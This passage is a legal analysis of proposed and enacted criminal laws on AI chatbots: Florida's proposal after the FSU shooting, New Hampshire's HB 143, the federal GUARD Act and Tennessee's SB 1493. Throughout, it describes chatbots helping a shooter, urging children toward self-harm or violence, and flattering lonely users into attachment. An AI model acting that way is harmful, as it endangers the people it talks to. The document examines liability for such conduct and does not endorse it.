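The mental state the offence requires would largely determine which companies risk prosecution. A strict liability offence could make a company guilty whenever an AI system under its control participates in a felony in Florida. The prosecutor would have to prove the felony, the company's control and the chatbot's participation, but not what anyone at the company knew. In the FSU case, the state already has much of this evidence in the chat logs, and the trial would mostly be about what "participates" means.

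A company would be equally guilty whether or not it had tested its chatbot carefully. A bank would also be guilty if its customer-service chatbot helped a fraudster polish a deceptive email. The largest services would be the most exposed to prosecution. If only one conversation in ten million gave real help to someone who went on to commit a felony, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would commit about ten offences daily, even with the best safeguards in the industry. Convictions would be poor evidence of how well a company had behaved, and they would soon lose their stigma.

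Legislators could soften the rule by allowing a defence of reasonable precautions, similar to the one in the United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010. Under that Act, a company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. With a similar law in Florida, prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee, and a company with good testing and filters could avoid conviction. But the company would have to persuade jurors that its safeguards were adequate when they had just heard how those safeguards failed.

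An offence based on recklessness would need more careful wording. It might apply to a company that knows its chatbot repeatedly gives practical help to users who have revealed violent plans, and that consciously disregards the danger. The prosecutor would have to prove that this pattern existed, that the company knew about it and had no good reason to leave it uncorrected, and that the chatbot then gave the same kind of help to someone who committed a violent felony. Test reports, complaints and records of earlier incidents could be evidence. The bill would also have to specify whether a junior tester's knowledge is enough or a senior manager must have known.

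Florida's manslaughter law already covers some of this conduct, but only if somebody dies. The new offence could apply to an arson or a kidnapping that everyone survived. It could also relax the rule on causation, so that the state would have to prove that the chatbot helped with the crime, but not that the crime depended on that help. That would remove one of the main weaknesses in a case against OpenAI over the FSU shooting.

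The most likely defendants would be companies with enough staff to discover a fault and a record of ignoring it. Examples are a large developer that released a model over its testers' objections, or the maker of a companion app that did nothing about months of complaints. The bank would normally avoid liability, but unfortunately a start-up that never tested its chatbot would too. Legislators could treat deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fault as knowing about it. That would cover a start-up that suspected a fault and chose not to look, but not one that was only careless.

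The word "pattern" is also hard to define. Developers cannot prevent every dangerous reply, and the large ones measure how often their models fail. A developer that finds in testing that its model gives dangerous help in 1% of the hardest cases knows about a pattern in some sense, even if every competitor does worse. The offence would make more sense if it required a specific fault that the developer could feasibly fix, such as a filter that stops working in long conversations. Legislators might allow some time for repairs, as SB 482 did, though 45 days would be far too long for a chatbot that is helping people to plan shootings.

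If the offence required intent, the state would have to prove that someone at the company wanted the chatbot to help people commit crimes. This would add little to accomplice liability, except that prosecutors could rely on a general criminal purpose without linking it to a particular fraud or shooting. The obvious targets would be sellers of chatbots made for criminals, such as WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in 2023 and was advertised as a tool for cybercrime. Such sellers are often anonymous or abroad, and they have no legitimate business that a Florida court could suspend. The evidence now public would not support a case against OpenAI under this version of the offence.

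Uthmeier's remarks leave it unclear whether the offence would require proof of fault. He said that a company whose product participates in a crime "is not a bystander", which sounds like strict liability. At the same press conference, according to WLRN, he asked how aware executives had been of the crimes and what "intentionality" lay behind the designs. Those questions concern fault, but he was describing his investigation under existing law, so they are weak evidence of what he wants in the bill.

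Recklessness seems the best of these choices, because it would extend current law without punishing companies that take reasonable care. Prosecutions would still be difficult, because the state would need internal records showing that somebody saw the danger. It has not yet produced such evidence against OpenAI.

Uthmeier also said that Ikner's questions should at least have led OpenAI to alert the police, which suggests a different offence. The legislature could require companies to report certain threats and punish those that fail to do so, whatever the chatbot replied. This would avoid having to decide whether a chatbot took part in a crime, but the statute would have to define how alarming a conversation must be before a company has to report it. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* points out that Uthmeier's proposal does not explain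 how companies should distinguish lawful from unlawful use while protecting privacy and free speech. If the threshold were low, companies would report many innocent conversations to the police, such as those with novelists and worried parents.

### Treating a chatbot's words as the company's act

Even if the offence required a mental state, the legislature would need a reason to treat a chatbot reply that no employee wrote as the company's act. A statute could simply declare that it is. Legal scholars have tried to find a principle that would justify such a rule, partly because a principle would also show the rule's proper limits.

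Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the most radical possibility, convicting the AI system itself, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focused on cases where software does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person is sufficiently to blame. A court might attribute the guilty mind of the people behind the system to the system itself, or use strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. It might also find the functional equivalent of intent in a system that gathers information and adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal. Sheppard's suggestion of a functional guilty mind for chatbots resembles this last idea.

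Abbott and Sarch thought that punishing an AI system was conceivable and could have some benefits, such as expressing society's condemnation. But they recommended more modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. A chatbot has no money or liberty to lose, so any penalty that hurts would fall on the company, without the court having asked whether the company had done anything wrong. The functional test also fits the FSU case badly. If ChatGPT had a goal when it explained how to operate a gun, it was presumably to answer the question, which is not an intent to kill.

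In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis argued that an algorithm should count as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company, rather than the algorithm, would then be liable for any harm the algorithm does, as if a human employee had done it. Diamantis worried that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing their workers with software. His test resembles Florida's outline, which refers to practical control and profit, and it would give the legislature a reason to exclude a company that merely passes a chatbot on.

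The comparison with employees explains how the chatbot's act becomes the company's, but it does not show that the company had a guilty mind. An employee has knowledge and intentions that the law can attribute to the company, but a chatbot may have neither. Diamantis tried to solve this problem in an earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), by arguing that a company's algorithms can form part of its mind. But if a court inferred intent from the chatbot's words alone, the company could be guilty of a serious crime even if everyone who worked there had tried to prevent it. For a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people, that would be very close to strict liability.

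In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that act on behalf of people and can cause harm, but don't have intentions the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company could avoid it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use these programs to objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care or a presumption that they intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

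This approach works better in civil law, from which Ayres and Balkin take their main examples, defamation and copyright. In a criminal trial, the presumption about intent would conflict with *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), where the US Supreme Court held that a judge could not tell jurors in a murder trial that the law presumes people to intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the state has to prove intent. A legislature can avoid this problem by writing an offence that requires only gross carelessness. But jurors would then need to know what careful behaviour looks like. There is little agreement yet on how much testing or monitoring a chatbot needs, so a company might not learn the standard until a jury convicted it of falling short.

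Ayres and Balkin offer the most useful starting point for Florida because their approach focuses on decisions the company could have made differently. It avoids treating ChatGPT as if it wanted Ikner to kill. For a serious crime, the legislature would also have to require proof that the company knew about the danger, which would bring the standard back to recklessness.

### When one company trains the model and another deploys it

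Uthmeier described his target as the corporation that "designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription". That fairly describes OpenAI's role in ChatGPT, but many chatbots are the work of more than one company.

Suppose a small firm sells a companion chatbot based on a large developer's model. The firm gives it the personality of a jealous boyfriend and switches off some of the developer's filters. The chatbot urges a user to attack her former husband, and she does. The developer had practical control over training, while the firm had practical control over deployment and the safety settings. Under a strict liability offence, both might be guilty because of the same reply. The developer could be guilty even if its contract prohibited the firm's changes.

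A recklessness standard would distinguish between the model's developer and the firm that operates the chatbot, but it might also let both escape conviction. The developer may know from its tests that the model gives way under emotional pressure, but not that anyone has used it to build a chatbot that plays a jealous boyfriend. The firm knows how its chatbot behaves but may never have seen the tests. Courts would have to stretch the disputed doctrine of collective knowledge considerably to combine what two separate companies know. Each company would also have a reason to avoid learning what the other knows. To counter this, the legislature could require developers to warn their business customers about known faults, and require operators to report dangerous conversations to developers.

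It would be fairer to make each company answer for the part it controlled. The firm would be the natural defendant if the attack resulted from the missing filters or the boyfriend's personality. The developer would be the better target if its standard product had the same fault and it had concealed the test results. Proving which part failed could be difficult because every reply depends on both the model's training and the operator's instructions. Investigators could rerun the conversation with the filters restored or a different personality, but because replies are partly random, they would need many runs and might get only a probability.

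Models that anyone can download are a harder case. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies, cannot recall the copies or restore safeguards that somebody has removed. If control over training is enough for guilt, the developer could be guilty years later because of a version that a stranger modified. If the law requires control over deployment, prosecutors may be able to charge only the operator, who could be a hobbyist or live abroad. Existing state chatbot laws largely avoid this question because they impose duties on operators. Florida's legislators would have to answer it because the proposal refers to design and training.

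## Offences limited to harm to minors: New Hampshire's law and the federal GUARD Act

New Hampshire already has a criminal offence for chatbot operators, and a committee of the US Senate has approved a federal one. Both are narrower than Florida's proposal because they protect only children. Phoenix Ikner was twenty at the time of the FSU shooting, so neither would apply to ChatGPT's answers to him. When no employee chose the chatbot's reply, a New Hampshire prosecutor must prove what the operator knew about that particular message, whereas a federal prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew, or recklessly ignored, about its chatbot.

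### Which chatbots New Hampshire's law covers

Governor Kelly Ayotte signed the New Hampshire law, HB 143, on 1 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB 143* (2025), the state House of Representatives passed an early version by 368 votes to 4, but approved the final version, which negotiators from both chambers had agreed, by 200 to 166. The law added paragraph III-a to section 639:3 of the Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA), which already made it a crime to endanger the welfare of a child.

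Paragraph III-a applies to the "owner or operator" of an online service. The New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent* lists several examples, including a "chat bot" and "character AI". A developer that only supplies its model to other companies probably falls outside the paragraph.

The list ends with a limiting phrase, "the sole purpose of which is to provide responsive open-ended generative communication" using AI. A companion app that only chats fits that description. ChatGPT may not, because it also searches the web, makes images and analyses spreadsheets. A prosecutor might argue that all of these are forms of open-ended generated communication, but that argument gets weaker as general assistants do more work on their users' behalf. It is also unclear whether the law covers a chatbot inside a social media app, since the state would have to treat the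 chatbot as a separate application.

Prosecutors could also argue that the phrase qualifies only the last item on the list, "other computer application", so the law covers the named kinds of chatbot whatever else they do. The comma before the phrase weakens that argument, because judges often take such a comma to mean that the phrase applies to the whole list. New Hampshire's criminal code helps the state a little, because it requires judges to read offences according to "the fair import of their terms", not strictly in the defendant's favour. No court appears to have settled the question.

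Wording like this is valuable to large companies. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some key products. It is unclear whether any company asked for New Hampshire's phrase.

The law also has two exemptions. One protects cloud, telecommunications and information services when they carry content that someone else created, so a company that merely hosts a chatbot's website is exempt. An operator that rents its model might claim this exemption by arguing that the developer created the words. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt many of the chatbot providers that the paragraph names.

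The other exemption unconditionally covers chatbots that are "integral or incidental to" a video game, television, streaming, a film or a "similar interactive experience". If a character in a game urges a twelve-year-old to hurt himself, the game company commits no offence under III-a, even if it knew. The maker of a companion app presented as interactive storytelling might claim this exemption too. The law therefore applies most clearly to apps that offer only chat and are not presented as entertainment.

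### What a New Hampshire prosecutor must prove

The message must be intended to "facilitate, encourage, offer, solicit, or recommend" that a child engage in one of five things:

- sexually explicit conduct
- making, or taking part in making, images of such conduct
- illegal use of drugs or alcohol
- self-harm or suicide
- a violent crime against another person

The child does not have to do any of them. The operator commits the offence by sending the message with the required knowledge, so New Hampshire prosecutors need not prove that the chatbot caused an injury or a death. Causation would be one of the hardest parts of a manslaughter case against OpenAI in Florida.

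However, the message must concern something the child would do "imminently", a word that also matters in free-speech law. A chatbot that urges a boy to get drunk tonight probably meets this requirement, but one that makes self-harm seem reasonable to him over several months may not, although it could do him far more damage.

The knowledge clause is a much bigger obstacle. An operator is guilty only if it "knows at the time" of sending a message to a child that the message "is made with the intent" to encourage one of the listed acts. The clause does not specify whose intent. If it means the operator's, the state must show that somebody at the company wanted to push a child towards harm. If it means the chatbot's, the state must persuade a court that software has intentions, and then prove that the operator knew about them.

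The text of New Hampshire's law requires much more for a conviction than MultiState's *New Hampshire AI Policy Overview* suggests. The overview, published by a company that tracks state legislation, attributes the intent to the chatbot and omits the operator's knowledge, which would make the offence close to strict liability.

Whoever's intent counts, the state would have difficulty with timing, because a chatbot usually generates and sends a reply within seconds, before any employee could read it. Suppose that the managers of a companion app have ignored two hundred complaints about messages encouraging children to hurt themselves. They have been reckless, but III-a requires knowledge, and when the chatbot sends such a message to another child, nobody at the company knows that the message exists. A prosecutor could argue that the managers were practically certain that more would follow,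 but a court would have to read the words "at the time" loosely to accept such general knowledge.

The state could prove knowledge in some situations. An operator that instructed its chatbot to steer children into sexual conversations would know the purpose of the messages because it had chosen that purpose. The state could also prove knowledge if an employee watched a live conversation and let it continue. Operators can also use a second program to filter each reply before the user sees it. If the filter labelled a reply as encouraging a child to self-harm and the system sent it anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew. This case is less certain because only software had classified the message, so the court would need to accept something like Diamantis's theory that a company's algorithms can form part of its mind.

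Prosecutors might do better with paragraph I, an older part of the same section, which covers anyone who knowingly endangers a child by "inducing" the child to do something dangerous. It lacks the "sole purpose" phrase, the exemption for games and the word "imminently". The state would still have to prove that the company knew it was endangering a child, but it could perhaps rely on what the company knew about the chatbot's general behaviour. The company would reply that the legislature wrote III-a for chatbots and that prosecutors cannot use paragraph I to avoid III-a's limits.

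A violation of III-a is a misdemeanour. The only felony in section 639:3 is soliciting a child under sixteen for certain sexual acts, under paragraph III. New Hampshire's general sentencing law caps a corporation's fine for a misdemeanour at $20,000. A large operator could easily pay that, though the publicity might harm its business.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have been prosecuted under III-a. A misdemeanour charge against a small operator could have attracted little attention, but a case against a well-known company would almost certainly have made the news. States have so far preferred civil suits. Eight have sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*).

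### A civil claim that families may be unable to bring

HB 143 also created a civil claim, RSA 507:8-k. It repeats the wording of the offence, so it has the same problems with knowledge and "sole purpose". Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement Action for Solicitation of Children Through Responsive Generative Communication*, an operator that breaks the rule is liable to the child, a parent or a "next friend" (an adult who acts for the child in court). The operator must pay for the harm it caused, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation.

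That looks like a right for families to sue, and HB 143's title calls it "a private right of action", but the section also gives the attorney general "the sole right of action" when an operator violates it.

The better reading seems to be that only the attorney general can sue under the law. Courts normally follow a law's text over its title, and the word "sole" is explicit. The attorney general can claim damages for harm to a child, so a company could still be liable to a family if the attorney general brought the case and the family received the money. A family's lawyer would argue that it makes little sense to declare a company liable to people who cannot sue it. The attorney general's exclusive right would not stop families from bringing ordinary negligence or product liability claims, as Megan Garcia did in Florida.

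Before suing, the attorney general must also warn the company and wait 90 days, twice as long as Florida's SB 482 would have allowed. No waiting period applies to a criminal charge. If the company gives satisfactory assurances that it has cured the violation and taken steps to prevent another, the attorney general cannot sue. A company could therefore fix its chatbot after a child was hurt and owe nothing under this section. But the attorney general decides which assurances are satisfactory, and might conclude that a company cannot cure a violation that led to a death.

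### The GUARD Act's two offences

The federal bill, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, or S. 3062, is closer to the recklessness offence that Florida could adopt. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

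The committee replaced the entire text of the bill, and some descriptions still rely on the old version. After the vote, K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported a maximum criminal fine of $100,000, but the approved version sets it at $250,000. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) contains both versions.

| | As introduced | As approved by the committee |
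|---|---|---|
| Who can commit the offences | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available |
| Sexual content | The chatbot "poses a risk of" drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct or images | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct, describes or simulates it to them erotically, or gives them certain sexual material |
| Self-harm and violence | The chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, with users of any age | The chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent unlawful violence or homicide |
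| Maximum criminal fine | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |
| Age checks | Users of all chatbots | Users of AI companions |

Under both versions, a company commits the offence by making a chatbot available while knowing the relevant fact about it or recklessly disregarding that fact. People at the company decide whether to launch a chatbot and keep it running, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone chose or read the harmful reply. The managers who ignored two hundred complaints would probably escape conviction under New Hampshire's III-a, but under the federal bill those complaints could be the main evidence against their company. Neither the federal offence nor New Hampshire's requires an injury to the child.

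The bill is also less strict about timing. Only physical or sexual violence must be "imminent", so the offence could cover a chatbot that leads a child towards suicide over several months.

The committee made the offences fairer by removing the words "poses a risk of". Every general-purpose chatbot poses some risk of producing sexual content, and a developer that published its test results would have been admitting that it knew of the risk. Under the new text, there is an offence only if the chatbot does what the bill forbids. But the bill does not specify how many times a chatbot must do so before a court can say that it "solicits" suicide. A single freak reply would seldom prove recklessness, because the company would have had no reason to expect it. It would be harder to judge a company that had measured a steady rate of such replies and tolerated it.

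Replacing "encourages" with "solicits, induces, or coerces" also narrows the bill. The law firm Covington (2026) still used "encourages" in its summary of the approved version, but the two wordings could lead to different verdicts. A chatbot that tells a distressed girl that her plan sounds sensible has encouraged her, but a defence lawyer could argue that it neither asked her to do anything nor caused her to decide.

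A company might also claim it did not know its users were children. That defence would be weak for a homework chatbot, but stronger for a general assistant whose users had all said they were adults. Prosecutors would then need evidence such as school-related conversations, complaints from parents or the company's own estimates of its users' ages.

*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, stresses the bill's "criminal penalties", but they are mild by the standards of federal criminal law. The bill provides no prison term, even for an executive who knew exactly what the chatbot was doing. Federal law classes an offence without a prison term as an infraction, the lowest grade, below any misdemeanour. The effect of the $250,000 fine depends on what counts as one offence. A large operator could treat it as a minor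 expense if making a chatbot available is a single offence, but the total could run to many millions of dollars if each affected child counts separately. The first reading seems more likely because the bill forbids making the chatbot available, but the text does not rule out the second.

### The ban on AI companions for minors

The rest of the bill is civil and has drawn most of the dispute. Companies would have to keep everyone under eighteen away from AI companions. The bill defines these as chatbots that simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and meet one of two further tests. The first is that the chatbot shows persistent affection for the user or takes part in interactions in which the user discloses emotions. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

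To enforce the ban, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account until it had verified that the user was an adult. It could rely on an identity document, or on age information from a bank, an app store or the maker of the user's operating system. Asking users to type their date of birth would not be enough on its own. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and none could claim to be a licensed professional such as a therapist. The federal attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, while state attorneys general could seek only injunctions.

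The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, opposed the original bill because it would have required age checks for nearly every tool that generates text. A teenager might have had to prove his age to get help with algebra or return a pair of shoes. The committee addressed much of this objection by limiting the checks to companions. EFF acknowledged the improvement but kept three main objections to the amended text. First, millions of Americans lack current identity documents or an account at a major bank, and others would rather give up a service than hand over such data. Second, parents could not simply approve a companion for their own child, even if it helped an isolated teenager practise conversation. Third, a vague definition combined with large penalties would lead companies, especially small ones, to shut out young users or remove useful features.

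EFF illustrates the vagueness of the definition with a customer-service chatbot that responds sympathetically to a frustrated customer. The bill probably excludes most of those, because it exempts software that gives limited replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. General assistants are a better example. A fifteen-year-old who tells ChatGPT about a break-up every evening is disclosing emotions, and its replies may well simulate an emotional interaction. OpenAI would have to check its users' ages, make ChatGPT colder or risk a court calling it a companion. Hawley's supporters might welcome either of the first two outcomes, but the bill does not clearly require either.

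NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, also objects to the age checks. Roll Call quotes Amy Bos, a NetChoice vice president, as calling the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" that would create stores of sensitive data for criminals to steal. The bill would require companies to collect as little data as possible and never share or sell it, which would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it.

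These criticisms mostly concern the ban and the age checks. EFF calls for "targeted enforcement against bad actors", which could include prosecuting a company that knows its chatbot solicits suicide and does nothing. Congress could pass the two offences without the rest of the bill. The offences might also survive if a court struck down the ban, because the bill's severability clause would keep the other provisions in force.

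The sponsors argue that companies could prevent these harms and have chosen not to. Parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after using chatbots watched the committee vote. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, argued that machines that can solve some of humanity's hardest problems can also be made to avoid leading children into self-harm, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Her argument is persuasive for known faults that a company has left in place, but a machine that can solve a hard problem once may still fail to behave well in every one of a billion conversations. The recklessness standard allows for this, while the companion ban applies whether or not a companion is safe.

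Hawley called the bill "very modest" and said he and his cosponsors could have gone further, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. "Very modest" fairly describes the offences in their final form, but it fits the ban less well, because even a seventeen-year-old with a parent's permission could not use an AI companion.

### The bill's prospects and its effect on state laws

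The GUARD Act has been awaiting a vote of the full Senate since May 2026. Fox News reported that Hawley was pressing the majority leader, John Thune, to schedule one. A House version, H.R. 8623, has sponsors from both parties. In early September, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, a campaign page supporting the bill, still listed the Senate version as pending. No floor vote appears to have taken place by early December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

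Congress is interested in the subject despite the delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the House passed its own children's online safety package in June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that a different Senate committee approved two rival measures in August, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Mitchell's *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* (2026) describes an alternative from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would limit chatbot use by children under thirteen without requiring age verification and would override conflicting state laws.

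The GUARD Act would leave more room for the states, because it would not affect the enforcement of any state law "at least as protective of users" as the Act. An offence like Florida's, which would protect adults as well as children, should meet that standard. New Hampshire's law is harder to classify. It covers drugs and alcohol, which the federal offences do not, but it requires knowledge, while recklessness would be enough under the federal bill. Even if a court found New Hampshire's law less protective, the clause does not expressly invalidate weaker laws. The state could argue that its offence should survive because a company can easily obey both laws.

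A wider deal in Congress could leave less room for state laws. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn were negotiating a deal that would combine children's safety rules, including age verification, with preemption of some state AI laws. Child-safety groups disliked that exchange, and White House officials were divided over how many state laws to override.

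## Tennessee's felony for training human-like chatbots, and why it became a study

In December 2025 two Tennessee Republicans, Senator Becky Massey and Representative Mary Littleton, introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to train a chatbot to seem human, even if the chatbot never said anything harmful. The bill, SB 1493 in the Senate and HB 1455 in the House, appears to be the only state bill to have proposed this. New Hampshire's law and the GUARD Act's offences concern what a chatbot says to children, while the Tennessee bill concerned how people train AI and made no distinction between children and adults. The version the legislature passed in April 2026 ordered a study and created no crime.

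### Eight forbidden aims

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493*, as introduced, would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do any of eight things. The second column of the table lists ordinary products and practices that the wording might also have covered.

| Forbidden training aim | What else it might have covered |
|---|---|
| Encourage or support suicide | A model that researchers make dangerous on purpose, to test whether a filter catches its replies |
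| Encourage or support criminal homicide | A villain in an interactive crime story |
| Provide emotional support, including in open-ended conversations | A general assistant that comforts a grieving user |
| Develop an emotional relationship with someone, or act as a companion | A talking robot that keeps people with dementia company |
| Act as a licensed health professional, or give information as if it were one | A simulated doctor for training nurses |
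| Act as a sentient human, or imitate human interaction so well that a user would feel able to befriend it | A language tutor that chats like a pen friend |
| Encourage people to cut themselves off from family, friends or caregivers, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information | A bank's assistant that asks for an account number |
| Simulate a human being, for example in looks, voice or mannerisms | An audiobook narrator, or a synthetic voice for someone who has lost their own |

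The bill did exclude customer-service bots, office software, some video game characters and simple voice assistants from its definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot". But the offence was to train "artificial intelligence", a term that covered almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. Under a literal reading, the bank's assistant would not have been a chatbot, but training it to ask for an account number would still have been a felony. A judge would probably have tried to give the exclusions some effect, since they would otherwise be pointless, but few companies would have wanted to depend on that.

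The offence was a Class A felony, the highest class in Tennessee apart from first-degree murder, which is punished separately. State law sets the prison term for Class A felonies at 15 to 60 years. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* gives 15 to 25 years, which is the range for offenders with little or no criminal record. Second-degree murder is also a Class A felony. Deliberately helping someone to commit suicide is a Class D felony, with a range of 2 to 12 years, so a person who trained a chatbot to console people could have received a longer sentence than one who helped a friend commit suicide.

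National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) accepted that the parts on suicide and homicide were uncontroversial, but warned that the rest would criminalise "core, mainstream features of virtually every major AI chatbot". That warning seems right. The bill also set the same penalty for all eight aims, so a prosecutor could have charged the maker of a friendly chatbot as severely as the maker of one trained to encourage homicide.

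Tennessee caps a corporation's fine for a Class A felony at $350,000, so the bill's civil claim would have worried a large developer much more. Any individual "aggrieved" by a violation could have sued for either actual losses, including emotional distress, or a fixed $150,000 in liquidated damages. Punitive damages and legal costs would have been added to either amount. If a thousand users had qualified, the fixed sums alone would have totaled $150 million. A judge could also have ordered the company to retrain the AI and to switch it off until the violation was corrected.

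### Punishing the training instead of the reply

Making training the criminal act had one advantage for prosecutors, which was that people choose how a chatbot is trained. They select the data, write sample conversations and decide which behaviour to reward. No employee chooses a chatbot's reply, and this is the main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI in Florida. The maker of a companion app also usually advertises what it trained the app to do. A Tennessee prosecutor would not have had to prove that anyone foresaw a particular conversation, or that the chatbot caused a death or hurt anybody. For most felonies, Tennessee holds a company liable only if a senior manager at least knowingly tolerated the crime. That requirement would seldom have protected a companion company, because its executives decide what the product is for.

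Criminal law sometimes punishes preparation before there is a victim. Possessing burglary tools is an example, but the prosecutor normally has to prove that the owner intended to use them for a burglary. SB 1493 did not require any further criminal purpose, so training an AI to provide emotional support would have been a crime in itself.

The bill would have applied even if the company never released the model. It had no exemption for safety researchers, who sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study how the fault arises or test a safeguard against it. However, operating a chatbot that somebody had already trained would not have been an offence. The bill applied to conduct from 1 July 2026, so a company could have kept offering a companion that it had trained in June. Training a safer replacement would have been a felony if the replacement was still a companion, which would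 have given companies a reason to keep their old models running.

The offence was also poorly suited to many companion apps. A small firm often rents a developer's model and gives it a personality through written instructions. The bill defined training as using data "and other information" to teach an AI system. Adjusting the model's internal numbers with sample love letters would clearly count. Written instructions to play a devoted boyfriend probably would not, because they don't change the model itself, though a court might have disagreed.

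The firm that designed the chatbot boyfriend might therefore have escaped prosecution, while the developer of the underlying model was at risk. The definition of training also included developing a large language model knowing that it "will be used to teach the A.I." This obscure clause seems to cover developers whose models go into someone else's chatbot. Other states' chatbot laws mostly put liability on the firm behind the chatbot instead of the model's developer.

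Jurisdiction would have been another difficulty, because a state can normally punish only crimes that take place at least partly on its territory. A chatbot may reply to a user in Nashville, but the training, which the bill would have made a crime, may take place entirely in another state. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is an exception among large developers because it has trained models in Memphis. Apart from xAI, those most exposed to prosecution would have been Tennessee's own start-ups and university researchers.

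### What it means to "knowingly train" a human manner

A model picks up jokes, sympathy and the word "I" while learning to predict human writing, whether or not the developer wants a human-like product. The developer shapes its manner more deliberately in later training.

Whether either stage would have been a crime depends on the meaning of "to" in "knowingly train artificial intelligence to". On a narrow reading, the developer must aim at one of the eight results. The first stage would then usually be lawful, since its aim is a capable model. But a developer that rewards warm replies to distressed users is deliberately training its model to provide emotional support, so even the narrow reading would have covered a good deal of the work on general assistants such as ChatGPT.

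On a broader reading, a developer would only need to know what the training would produce. Under Tennessee's criminal code, people knowingly cause a result if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. Every developer knows that training on human writing produces software with a human manner, so developing almost any large language model could have been a felony. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might also be reasonably certain that its model would eventually support somebody's suicide, despite its efforts to prevent that.

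The narrow reading seems better, because training something to do a task ordinarily means that the task is the aim. But the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), which studies policy for the state legislature and is now responsible for the study, has described the offence more broadly. According to its *Research Plan* (2026), the bill would have covered training AI "in such a way as might cause one of several harms". The bill did not define the offence that way, and if it had, careful developers would have been guilty along with careless ones.

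The narrow reading also leaves a gap. Suppose a company rewards whatever replies its users rate most highly, and the resulting chatbot flatters people so much that lonely users become attached to it. Nobody trained it to form relationships, so there is no offence. If managers then read reports about these users and reward the same kind of reply in the next model, a jury might infer that attachment had become an aim. But the managers might have wanted high ratings and not cared about the attachment, which would be recklessness, and the bill did not cover recklessness.

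Emotional support was probably the worst choice among the eight aims. TACIR cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that about one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. Some of them will tell a chatbot that they want to die. The original version of the CHAT Act, another bill from the same session, would have required chatbots to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026). A developer that trained its model to answer such a user with sympathy and a crisis line number would have been obeying the CHAT Act, but might have committed a Class A felony under SB 1493.

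### From felony to study in one day

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted seven to none on 24 March 2026 to recommend SB 1493 with an amendment. Two members were present but did not vote, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills. When the full Senate took up the bill on 23 April, senators withdrew two earlier amendments, the first apparently the committee's, and adopted a third that replaced the whole text.

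According to LegiList's *SB 1493*, the Senate replaced the proposed felony with a plan for a Tennessee Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council. The council would have studied the dangers of AI and online content, especially for children, along with possible protections and other states' methods. It would have had to recommend legislation or changes to existing rules by 31 December 2026. The Senate passed this version by 27 votes to none.

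Later the same day, the House dropped the council and gave the study to TACIR, with a report due to the governor and the speakers of both chambers by 31 January 2027. The House vote was 88 to 0, and the Senate accepted the change by 26 to 4. Both votes were for the study, and neither chamber ever passed the felony. Governor Bill Lee signed the bill on 22 May, and it became Public Chapter 1066.

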